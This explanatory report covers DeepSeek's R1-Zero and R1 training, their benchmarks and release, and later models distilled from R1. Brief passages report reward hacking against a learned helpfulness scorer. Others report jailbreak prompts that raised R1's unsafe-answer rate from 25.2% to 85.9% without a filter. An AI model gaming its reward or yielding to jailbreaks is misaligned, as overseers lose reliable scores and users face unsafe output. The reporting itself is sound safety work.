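The last term in the objective, βDᵢ, is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, which is an earlier version of the model in training. Dᵢ estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If x is π_ref(oᵢ | q) / π(oᵢ | q), then

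Dᵢ = x − ln x − 1.

The penalty is zero when the two models give the same probability and positive otherwise. Before it is multiplied by β, the constant that sets its weight, the penalty is 0.19 if the new model doubles the reference probability and 0.31 if the new model halves that probability.

For R1-Zero, the weight on the KL penalty, β, was only 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the model's changes within each 400 steps, but the model could still end up very far from V3. PPO usually subtracts its KL penalty from the reward at every token. DeepSeek points out that the total penalty then grows with the length of the answer, which may discourage the model from writing more.

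Computing ρᵢ for an entire rollout would give a very unstable number. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the rollout becomes 2.7 times as likely. The full objective in *DeepSeekMath* uses a separate ratio for each token and averages over the rollout's length. As a result, when two wrong answers have the same negative advantage, each token in a 10,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty that each token in a 1,000-token answer gets. Some open replications later removed the division by length for this reason.

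### The run

Each training step used 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question, or 512 rollouts. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts, which took a little over eight days on 512 chips. It generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them at random into 16 batches, one for each step. By the sixteenth batch, DeepSeek had updated the model 15 times since it generated the rollouts, so the ratio in the objective was no longer 1 and the clipping could take effect.

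The maximum rollout length was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 tokens after that, compared with 1,024 in *DeepSeekMath*. A rollout that hits the limit before reaching an answer scores 0, so a low limit would have taught the model to keep its reasoning short.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, or 86.7% with majority voting. Human contestants average 37.8%. On MATH, accuracy on the three easiest of the five difficulty levels reached 90% to 95% early in training and stayed there. Most of the later progress came on the hardest level, where accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

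The table compares R1-Zero with the o1 model that OpenAI described in September 2024 and with the ordinary chat version of V3. Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings, and LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming contest problems. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often another language model prefers the tested model's replies.

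| Benchmark | R1-Zero | o1 (September 2024) | V3 chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 77.9% | 74.4% | 39.2% |
| MATH-500 | 95.9% | 94.8% | 90.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 77.3% | 59.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 63.4% | 36.2% |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1843 | 1134 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6% | not given | 86.1% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | not given | 70.0% |

R1-Zero matched o1 in mathematics and nearly matched it in science, but was well behind in programming. Its AIME score may be somewhat inflated. DeepSeek used AIME as its main validation set during development, so AIME results guided its choices, which tends to raise the final score. V3's pre-training text also runs to July 2024, months after the 2024 exam, so it could include the exam problems. DeepSeek took its math problems for RL from pre-2023 competitions and removed text that overlapped with the tests, but it admits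 that its filter cannot catch paraphrases. Neither issue seems large enough to explain a 62-point rise during RL.

ARC Prize independently tested the models on abstract puzzles unlike the mathematics problems in R1-Zero's training. R1-Zero solved 14% of them, R1 15.8%, and o1 on its lowest setting 20.5%. The small gap between R1-Zero and R1 suggests that R1's additional fine-tuning helped little on these puzzles. However, R1-Zero used about 11,000 tokens per puzzle, compared with about 6,000 for R1.

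### Why the AIME score changed

When R1 came out in January 2025, the first version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave R1-Zero's score at the end of the run as 71.0%, slightly below o1's 74.4%. The current version gives 77.9%.

A longer run probably accounts for most of the difference. Epoch AI estimated about 8,000 steps from the charts in the paper's first version, and the current version reports 10,400. The length limit doubled at step 8,200, and the paper reports that accuracy and answer length both jumped then. The 71.0% score therefore seems to come from a copy of the model saved before the change.

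That does not explain all the numbers. The GPQA score also rose, from 73.3% to 75.8%, but the scores on MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces are identical in the two versions. A model is unlikely to gain seven points on AIME and stay exactly the same on three other tests, so DeepSeek may have carried over some of the older results. The majority-vote score on AIME is also 86.7% in both versions, or 26 of the 30 problems. If that figure is right for both models, the last part of training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

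*DeepSeek-R1 (Nature Version)*, a reader's notes on the later paper, goes further and suggests that DeepSeek artificially extended the flat end of the new AIME curve. The notes give little evidence for this beyond the shape of the line and the shorter range of the original chart, and accuracy could have leveled off on its own.

### Longer answers and the "aha moment"

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although DeepSeek gave no reward for length. Epoch AI estimated from charts in the paper's first version that answers averaged about 4,000 tokens over the run and about 8,000 near its end. The most likely cause is that longer attempts had more room to check a step or try a second method, so they were correct more often and received positive advantages more often. GRPO's division by length may also have contributed, because it weakened the penalty on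 long wrong answers.

DeepSeek also looked for signs of reflection in the model's answers. Three people drew up a list of words such as "wait", "mistake", "however", "verify" and "check", and DeepSeek counted them throughout training. The count rose five- to sevenfold. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the count isn't adjusted for answer length. Answers five times as long would contain about five times as many of these words even if the model reflected at the same rate.

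The pattern for "wait" is more telling because length alone cannot easily explain it. The word hardly appeared in early training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. But that increase came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit, so the model may have used the word more because it had more room to start again.

The most famous example comes from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides twice and arrives at

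x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0,

which is awkward to solve for x. After some further work it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then returns to the original equation and goes through the squaring again. (One way out is to treat the long equation as a quadratic in a. This leaves a single valid solution, x = (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2.)

The printed passage is cut off before the end, so it shows the model interrupting itself but not what it found. In the first version of the paper, DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" for its researchers as well as the model, and cited it as evidence that RL can produce sophisticated strategies that nobody taught the model. Other researchers soon asked whether the base model was already writing such passages before RL.

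Reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to describe the model in less human terms in the published paper, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. One reviewer, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News for *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* that it was too early to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the model. The scores and the growing length of the responses are solid findings, but an "aha" in the text is not evidence of a sudden insight, since a model can learn to write the word because attempts containing it tended to reach the correct answer.

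### Where R1-Zero fell short

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, and its final reply typically gave only the answer, with no explanation. These faults follow from the reward, which was the same for a clear chain of thought as for one that switched languages halfway, as long as both ended in the right answer. DeepSeek thinks the model may have mixed the two languages because V3's training text is mostly in Chinese and English.

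Training on checkable answers also seems to have made the model worse at following instructions. The V3 base model scored 58.6% on IF-Eval, and R1-Zero scored 46.6%. The accuracy reward did not depend on whether the model followed a user's instructions about form, and the format reward covered only one fixed layout.

### The runs that failed on small models

Early in the project, DeepSeek tried this kind of RL on a 7-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and on a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers got longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and did not become more accurate. Pure RL produced large gains when DeepSeek moved to models of 32 billion, 230 billion and finally 671 billion parameters.

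The same kind of reward brought a strong base model to the level of o1 but did not meaningfully improve a weak one. DeepSeek concluded that the method depends heavily on the base model and advised other researchers to use large ones. The failures with weak models are consistent with how GRPO calculates its updates, and they make it less likely that the answer check alone explains the strong model's gains.

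Size cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek also succeeded with a small model. It ran about 10,000 updates on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024. That was a month before OpenAI announced o1, so the model's training text could not have included solutions copied from o1. After the updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Alibaba's heavy training on mathematics had apparently enabled the model to produce enough correct attempts to learn from, though it still finished more than 55 points below R1-Zero.

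## R1: the full training pipeline and what was released

R1-Zero could solve competition problems, but its chains of thought were hard to read and its replies explained nothing. DeepSeek wanted a model with the same reasoning ability that people could also use. It trained this model from the V3 base model rather than from R1-Zero, in four stages: a small round of supervised fine-tuning, RL, a much larger round of fine-tuning, and more RL. R1-Zero generated examples for the first stage.

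### The cold start

DeepSeek calls the first stage a cold start. It gathered thousands of reasoning problems, had R1-Zero attempt each one several times, and kept the attempts that were readable and reached the right answer. Human annotators rewrote some of these chains of thought in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote many more, using the human versions as examples, and people checked the results. V3 translated mixed-language chains into the language of the question. It also added a short worked solution at the end.

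The examples are written in the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I", because DeepSeek believed users would find that more engaging. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this style may lead users to trust the model too much, and says the vivid reasoning patterns come mainly from DeepSeek's design choices. R1's reflective tone is therefore poor evidence of how it reaches its answers.

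### A reward for staying in one language

The second stage repeated R1-Zero's RL from this new starting point. The chains of thought still drifted between languages during training, so DeepSeek made one addition, a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. Ignoring the format reward, a correct solution with 90% of its words in that language earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, more than the 1 earned by a wrong solution entirely in that language.

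The language reward can still have a large effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If all 16 rollouts in a group were correct, they would have had no effect in R1-Zero's training. With the language reward, if 15 of them stay in one language and score 2 while the last scores 1.9, the mean is 1.994 and the standard deviation is 0.024, so the last rollout gets an advantage of −3.87. A single correct answer among 16 would get an advantage of the same size, but positive.

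DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without it, the model mixed languages more as training went on. The reward kept the mixing under control, hardly changed math scores, and slightly lowered programming scores. DeepSeek accepted the lower scores to get readable text.

### Starting again with 800,000 examples

When the first RL stage stopped producing gains, DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate training data. It sampled several solutions to each problem and discarded those that were wrong or whose chains of thought mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks. About 600,000 examples remained. Some came from questions that a fixed rule could not grade, so V3 compared the model's answer with a reference answer.

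About 200,000 more examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks. Many came from the data DeepSeek had used to train V3's chat version. V3 wrote chains of thought for some of these requests, but not for greetings like "hello".

DeepSeek then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the V3 base model on the whole set. Mathematics and programming make up 97% of the reasoning examples, while science and logic have about 10,000 each. The average example is 5,355 tokens, so the set contains about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the number in V3's pre-training text. Most examples contain a single exchange, which DeepSeek warns may limit R1 in longer conversations.

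### Rewards for helpfulness

The final RL stage ran for 1,700 steps. Fixed rules still scored mathematics, programming and logic, but they can't score general requests such as poems or advice, so DeepSeek trained two reward models for these, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. To create the helpfulness model's training data, V3 wrote its own answer to a request, compared two other replies with it, and chose the better of the two. The helpfulness model scored only R1's final reply, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The harmlessness model also scored the chain of thought.

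The reward hacking that DeepSeek saw on Codeforces problems came from training against the helpfulness model, a learned scorer. To limit it, DeepSeek used general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400 steps. This did not fix the scorer's flaws, but it gave the model being trained less time to exploit them.

### What each stage contributed

DeepSeek tested the model after every stage. In the table, CNMO is China's national high school mathematics olympiad, and Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages.

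| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first RL | After 800,000 examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
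| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| IF-Eval | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

After the cold start, the model's AIME score was 19 points below R1-Zero's final score, but it had not yet been through any RL. R1-Zero had scored only 15.6% at the start of its own RL run, so a few thousand good examples apparently raised the score by more than 40 points.

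The first RL stage then raised the math scores by about 15 points but barely improved instruction-following. After the large round of fine-tuning, the model scored 78.1% on AIME, slightly above the 74.0% of the model whose solutions it was trained on. DeepSeek had removed the wrong solutions, which may explain the gain, though the gap is only about one problem. The software examples in the same round probably explain most of the jump on Aider-Polyglot.

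In the last stage, R1's AIME score rose by less than two points and its AlpacaEval score by more than 25. The AlpacaEval gain warrants some caution because a language model judges the replies, and R1 had just trained against a scorer built from another language model's preferences. But people also rated R1 highly on Chatbot Arena, where they compare anonymous replies. On January 24, 2025, it tied for first with o1 and a Google model in the site's ranking that adjusts for style.

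R1 still scored below R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond and CNMO. The language reward may have lowered its scores, and its RL was also shorter, at about 80 hours compared with 198 for R1-Zero on the same number of chips. R1 also scored below V3 on a test of Chinese factual knowledge, 63.7% to 68.0%, mainly because safety training made it refuse some questions. DeepSeek says it would have scored over 70% without that training.

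For competition mathematics, the recipe was about as simple as its reputation, since all the extra stages left R1 only two points above R1-Zero on AIME. The stages mattered much more for programming, where R1-Zero solved 17% of the hardest LiveCodeBench problems and R1 solved 34%, with gains at every stage. The full pipeline needed a finished R1-Zero, human annotators, two reward models, and V3 to translate, judge and rank. A lab that copied only the answer check could hope for something like R1-Zero, but it would need much more to make R1.

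### R1 against o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1. The company had trouble accessing that model from mainland China, so it used OpenAI's published scores. Ten benchmarks have results for both models.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
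| LiveCodeBench | programming contests | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software bugs | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| DROP | reading comprehension | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| Codeforces rating | programming contests | 2029 | 2061 |
| MMLU | general academic knowledge | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot | code editing | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

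R1 and o1 each lead on five benchmarks. R1's leads are all small, and its lead on AIME is less than a fifth of a problem. The LiveCodeBench comparison is also doubtful, because *DeepSeek-R1* lists the same 63.4% score for the September version of o1 as for the version compared here.

R1's two large losses are on SimpleQA and Aider-Polyglot. SimpleQA mostly tests factual recall, and RL on math problems is unlikely to teach a model obscure facts. DeepSeek attributes the Aider-Polyglot result to a shortage of software engineering problems in its RL data. Nature Asia's summary of the later journal paper also lists software engineering among R1's weaknesses, along with sensitivity to prompt wording and occasional mixing of languages.

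AIME 2025 provides a cleaner comparison because it took place in February 2025, after R1's release, so its problems could not have been in R1's training data. R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers out of 15, compared with 12.0 for o1, 3.3 for V3's chat version, and 6.2 for human contestants. R1 had a tiny lead over o1 on the 2024 exam and trailed it slightly on this one, but there is little sign that memorized problems explain R1's performance. R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, but not in factual knowledge.

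DeepSeek also tested R1 on 366 problems from other 2024 mathematics contests. R1 solved 61.8% of them, compared with 24.7% for GPT-4o. It was noticeably weaker in geometry and combinatorics than in algebra and number theory. Without being told how much to write, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning on the easier problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

### The release

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released R1's parameters under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, modify and sell them. It also released R1-Zero and six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. DeepSeek made R1 available through its website and paid service the same day.

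Users could read R1's whole chain of thought, and the terms explicitly allowed them to train other models on it. OpenAI, by contrast, hid o1's reasoning, partly to keep competitors from using it.

DeepSeek's paid service charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. At those rates, a 10,000-token answer cost about two cents from R1 and 60 cents from o1. VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* put the saving at 95% in its headline. These prices don't show what either company spent on training or running its model.

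R1 was free to download, but DeepSeek's sample instructions for running the full model assume 16 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Even so, R1 became the most popular open-weight model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, with 10.9 million downloads by September 2025, according to Scientific American.

DeepSeek released R1 without the safety filter it used on its own service. The filter flags conversations that contain risky keywords and sends them to V3, which checks whether the reply should be withdrawn. DeepSeek later tested R1 with and without the filter on 1,120 questions about subjects such as crime and self-harm. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of them. When DeepSeek added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, the figure rose to 85.9%. With the filter, that figure was 4.3%, mostly because the service refused to answer.

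V3's chat version, also without a filter, gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the jailbreak prompts. The two models share a base, so R1's different training probably made it much easier to misuse. DeepSeek advised anyone offering R1 to the public to add a similar filter, but could not make them do so.

R1 is more accurately described as "open-weight" than as "fully open-source", the term used in DeepSeek's release notice. DeepSeek published code for running R1 but did not release the training code or data. The OSAI Index, which assesses how open AI models are, found that the paper described DeepSeek's techniques but gave no information about the pre-training or post-training data. Other researchers could use R1 and study its outputs, but to repeat the training they had to write their own software and collect their own problems to train the model on.

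### The Nature paper

Nature published a revised version of the paper on September 17, 2025, and put R1 on its cover. R1 was apparently the first major language model to go through peer review. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, told Scientific American that the risks of these systems are very hard to evaluate unless companies share much of this process.

Unlike the January paper, the revision included stage-by-stage results, the number and kinds of training problems, detailed settings, safety tests and the $294,000 training cost. Its account of reward hacking is especially useful to other labs because it shows how long DeepSeek was willing to train against its preference model. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models.

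Subbarao Kambhampati, another peer reviewer, told Science News that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", but he objected to treating the chain of thought as a record of how the model solves a problem. R1's reward depends on the answer, so training also reinforces any dead ends on the way to a correct answer. A researcher in AI governance who had published a critical review of the study asks what standards should apply when large models appear as scientific achievements, in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* (Springer Nature Communities).

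The paper still falls short of repeatability. DeepSeek gave the reviewers its fine-tuning and RL data as an attachment. The January 2026 version of *DeepSeek-R1* says that the same data is publicly available, but it has only "xxx" where the web address should be.

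## Small models trained on R1's outputs

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models made by distillation, which meant training them on R1's outputs. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning (RL) to these models, yet the best of them scored within about seven points of R1 on AIME 2024. Other groups soon trained reasoning models on a thousand examples or fewer, in one case with a few dollars' worth of computing time.

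### The six students

DeepSeek started with six models that other companies had released, four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama 3 family. It fine-tuned each one for two or three passes over the 804,745 examples used in R1's own large round of fine-tuning. Those examples came from an intermediate version of R1, and partly from V3, rather than from the finished R1.

In this kind of training, the student predicts the teacher's text one token at a time. For a solution of T tokens, training lowers

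loss = −(1/T) Σ ln p(tokenₜ | question and earlier tokens),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. A token with probability 0.25 adds 1.39 to the sum, and one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69. Every token in a 5,000-token solution provides a correction, while an outcome reward provides one number for the whole attempt. The student also doesn't have to solve the problem first, which helps weak models most.

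| Model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, majority of 64 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 52.7% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 83.3% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama 8B | 50.4% | 80.0% | 89.1% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7% | 80.0% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 83.3% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama 70B | 70.0% | 86.7% | 94.5% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
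| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 13.4% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest distilled model has 1.5 billion parameters, which take up about three gigabytes, so it can run on an ordinary laptop. Distillation made it good at competition mathematics but did not make it a better model overall. It scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, but only about half as high on LiveCodeBench and well below it on graduate-level science.

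AIME scores rose steeply with size up to 14 billion parameters and then leveled off. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 2.6 points below a Qwen model less than half its size, a gap of less than one problem. DeepSeek built the two smallest Qwen models from versions that Alibaba had specialized in mathematics. This probably helps explain why the 7B Qwen beat the 8B Llama on AIME but not on LiveCodeBench.

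DeepSeek used only fine-tuning on the students, to show what distillation could do by itself. It expected that adding RL would raise their scores substantially, but left that to other researchers.

### Distillation against RL at 32 billion parameters

A lab could also run RL directly on a small model, without a teacher. DeepSeek tried this with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, which it had also used for distillation. It trained the model on mathematics, programming and science questions for more than 10,000 steps, with the same number of rollouts per step as R1-Zero. That makes over five million rollouts, more than six times the number of examples in the distillation set.

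| Benchmark | 32B, RL alone | 32B, distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024, majority of 64 | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The RL run brought the model about level with QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model Alibaba released in November 2024. But the distilled model solved nearly eight more of the 30 AIME problems than the RL-trained model and scored higher on every other test.

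*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distilling a stronger model into a small one works very well, whereas large-scale RL on the small model takes enormous computing power and may still not match distillation. It also concludes that, although distillation is economical, progress beyond the current frontier may require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

The distilled model's advantage in the table also came from RL, since it was trained on solutions from a model twenty times its size that had learned to produce them through RL. The result shows that, at least with DeepSeek's methods, applying RL to the large model and training the small one on its outputs works better than applying RL to the small model directly.

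The 47.0% is also the result of one training run, not the limit for models of that size. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares models built on the same Qwen base and finds that DAPO, a later RL-trained model, outperforms a distilled one. Another RL-trained model in that comparison did worse, possibly because its training questions were too easy. For small models, though, later overviews mostly agree with DeepSeek. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes distillation as cheaper and notably more effective than RL, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says it often outperforms RL.

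### How few examples were enough

Sky-T1, the first of the famous low-cost models, came out in early January 2025, before R1, and was trained on the outputs of a different model, QwQ-32B-Preview. NovaSky, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, collected QwQ's solutions to mathematics, programming and science problems, threw out the wrong ones, and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the rest in a tidier format. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the resulting 17,000 examples took 19 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $450 at rental prices. It raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 43.3%.

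NovaSky described Sky-T1 as on par with o1-preview. That was fair for mathematics and programming, but on GPQA Diamond, Sky-T1 scored 56.8% against o1-preview's 75.2%. An early version scored 43.3% on AIME after training on only 3,000 to 4,000 math problems, then fell to 36.7% when NovaSky added programming examples. The score recovered with harder problems of both kinds.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) cut the number of examples to 1,000. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as the teacher, having it write solutions to 59,000 questions. They dropped every question that either of two ordinary Qwen models could answer, then picked from 50 subject areas, favoring questions with long chains of thought. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or seven GPU-hours, which costs about $20 at the price NovaSky used.

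The resulting model, s1, scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, and 56.7% with a technique called budget forcing. Whenever the model is about to end its chain of thought, the program blocks the ending and adds the word "Wait", so the model continues. In one example, s1 counts two r's in "raspberry", then rereads the question after a "Wait" and finds three. The gain on AIME amounts to two problems, and it leveled off after about six interruptions, when the model could start repeating itself.

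The choice of questions mattered more. Training on a random 1,000 from the same pool gave 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 took 394 GPU-hours and gave 53.3%, only one problem more than the chosen 1,000. Only 53.6% of the solutions in the final set were correct. The student model seems to have learned mainly how to work through a problem at length, which it can learn even from a chain of thought that ends in a wrong answer.

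A week later, Muennighoff and colleagues had R1 answer the same 1,000 questions and repeated the training with its answers. The new version, s1.1, scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 without budget forcing. On AIME 2025 it scored 50.0%, compared with 26.7% for the original. The questions and the student model were the same, so the improvement came from R1's solutions.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 817 worked solutions, and it scored 57.1% on AIME 2024. The solutions came from several sources, including R1, its 32-billion-parameter distilled model, versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and people. The paper's abstract describes the result as a rise from 6.5%, but that is the score of the same model after fine-tuning on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions. Without fine-tuning it scored 16.5%, so the ordinary solutions had made it worse.

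Ye and colleagues argue that the model already had the mathematical knowledge from pre-training, and that a few good examples were enough to bring it out. They tested this by training an older Qwen model on the same 817 examples. It had the same architecture and number of parameters but less mathematics and code in its pre-training, and it scored only 10.0%. Muennighoff and colleagues also think the ability was already present. This explanation is convincing for a strong 32-billion-parameter model, because a thousand solutions contain too little mathematics to teach the subject from scratch. It also means that the success of training on so few examples depended on Alibaba's very large pre-training run.

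Comparisons between these projects are rough. The three groups measured the same untrained Qwen model at 16.5%, 16.7% and 26.7% on AIME 2024. Muennighoff and colleagues list DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student at 72.6% in one table (DeepSeek's own figure) and at 58.3% in another. The student was trained on 800 times as many examples as s1.1, which nearly matched the lower figure but fell 16 points short of the higher one.

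### Smaller students needed more

Training on a thousand examples helped smaller models less. NovaSky tried 7- and 14-billion-parameter models and saw only modest gains, partly because the models' outputs were repetitive. A much more thorough study, *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), ran over 1,000 experiments, most of them on 31,600 examples each, to find out which questions, teacher models and filters produced the best student model.

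Guha and colleagues' first large dataset contained 114,000 examples from R1, and the 7-billion-parameter model they trained on it scored 29.3% on AIME 2024. An earlier model of that size, trained on 17,000 examples, had scored 14.3%. Training on a second version of the dataset, with about a million examples, raised the score to 60.7%, and a third, with 1.2 million, raised it to 69.0%. The recipe also improved between versions, so the number of examples doesn't explain the whole rise. Still, they found that a 7-billion-parameter model did worse when trained on the smaller s1.1 and LIMO datasets than on theirs.

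For the third version they replaced R1 with QwQ-32B, the finished successor to QwQ-32B-Preview. QwQ-32B scored lower than R1 on the benchmarks but was the better teacher, which shows that a model's score is a poor guide to how well other models learn from it. They tried many ways of filtering out wrong solutions, and none made a significant difference. That fits with s1, whose training set had wrong answers to nearly half its questions.

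| Model | Teacher | Examples | Starting model | Cost of fine-tuning | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 152 GPU-hours, about $450 | 43.3% |
| s1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 7 GPU-hours, about $20 | 50.0%, or 56.7% with budget forcing |
| s1.1 | R1 | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | not given | 56.7% |
| LIMO | R1, other models and people | 817 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | not given | 57.1% |
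| OpenThinker-7B | R1 | 114,000 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | not given | 29.3% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 1.2 million | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | not given | 69.0% |

### Cheap to copy

The evidence here supports the claim that copying a reasoning model is cheap, but not that creating one is. News reports often merged the two claims when covering projects like NovaSky's, which was announced in a post titled "Train your own O1 preview model within $450".

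The $450 covered only the last 19 hours of a much longer process, since Alibaba had already paid to pre-train the Qwen model and build the teacher. The $20 for s1 likewise leaves out the cost of developing Gemini, generating 59,000 solutions with it, and the team's other training runs. LIMO's creators filtered tens of millions of problems down to 817, partly by testing which ones R1 and other strong models usually failed. Guha and colleagues say that exploring the possible recipes properly is too expensive for many researchers.

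DeepSeek's own figures show the same imbalance. The company used 5,000 GPU-hours to create its fine-tuning data, compared with 101,000 for the R1-Zero run. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a division of labor in which the compute-intensive model explores and verifies, while the distilled model executes quickly.

The students also did not outperform their teachers on AIME 2024. Sky-T1 scored 43.3% and its teacher 50.0%. With budget forcing, s1 came close to Gemini's 60.0%, while LIMO and DeepSeek's students stayed below R1's 79.8%. Cheap distillation can spread an ability quickly once one lab has it and lets others see the chains of thought, but none of these projects showed that a lab could reach a new level of ability for $450.

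### What imitation leaves out

*ReJump* (2025) examines what distilled models learn from their teachers by mapping each chain of thought as a set of partial solutions and the jumps between them. The distilled models mostly reasoned more like their teachers than like the models they started from. They reached the right answer more often, largely because they tried more solutions, and more varied ones, even though each solution was less likely to be correct than one from the original model. In a rougher comparison, the RL-trained QwQ-32B explored, checked and overthought more than DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model.

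Researchers still disagree about whether distillation or RL does more to extend a model's abilities. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) argues that pre-training largely limits what RL can achieve, while distillation can add new reasoning from a teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites studies for and against that claim about RL. The s1 and LIMO results complicate the case for distillation, because their small datasets seem to have brought out an ability the student already had. The 7-billion-parameter models kept improving with hundreds of thousands of examples, which looks more like learning something new.

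RL after distillation does raise scores, as DeepSeek expected. Guha and colleagues tested two models, AceReason and Skywork-OR1, whose developers had applied RL to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student. (DeepScaleR did the same with the smallest student.)

| 7B model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's student | distillation | 51.3% | 38.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 | distillation, then RL | 68.3% | 47.3% |
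| AceReason | distillation, then RL | 71.0% | 50.7% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | distillation on better data | 69.0% | 53.3% |

Both RL-trained models gained at least 17 points on the 2024 exam and at least nine on the 2025 exam. But OpenThinker3 did about as well without RL, so training on better examples than DeepSeek's could probably have produced part of those gains.

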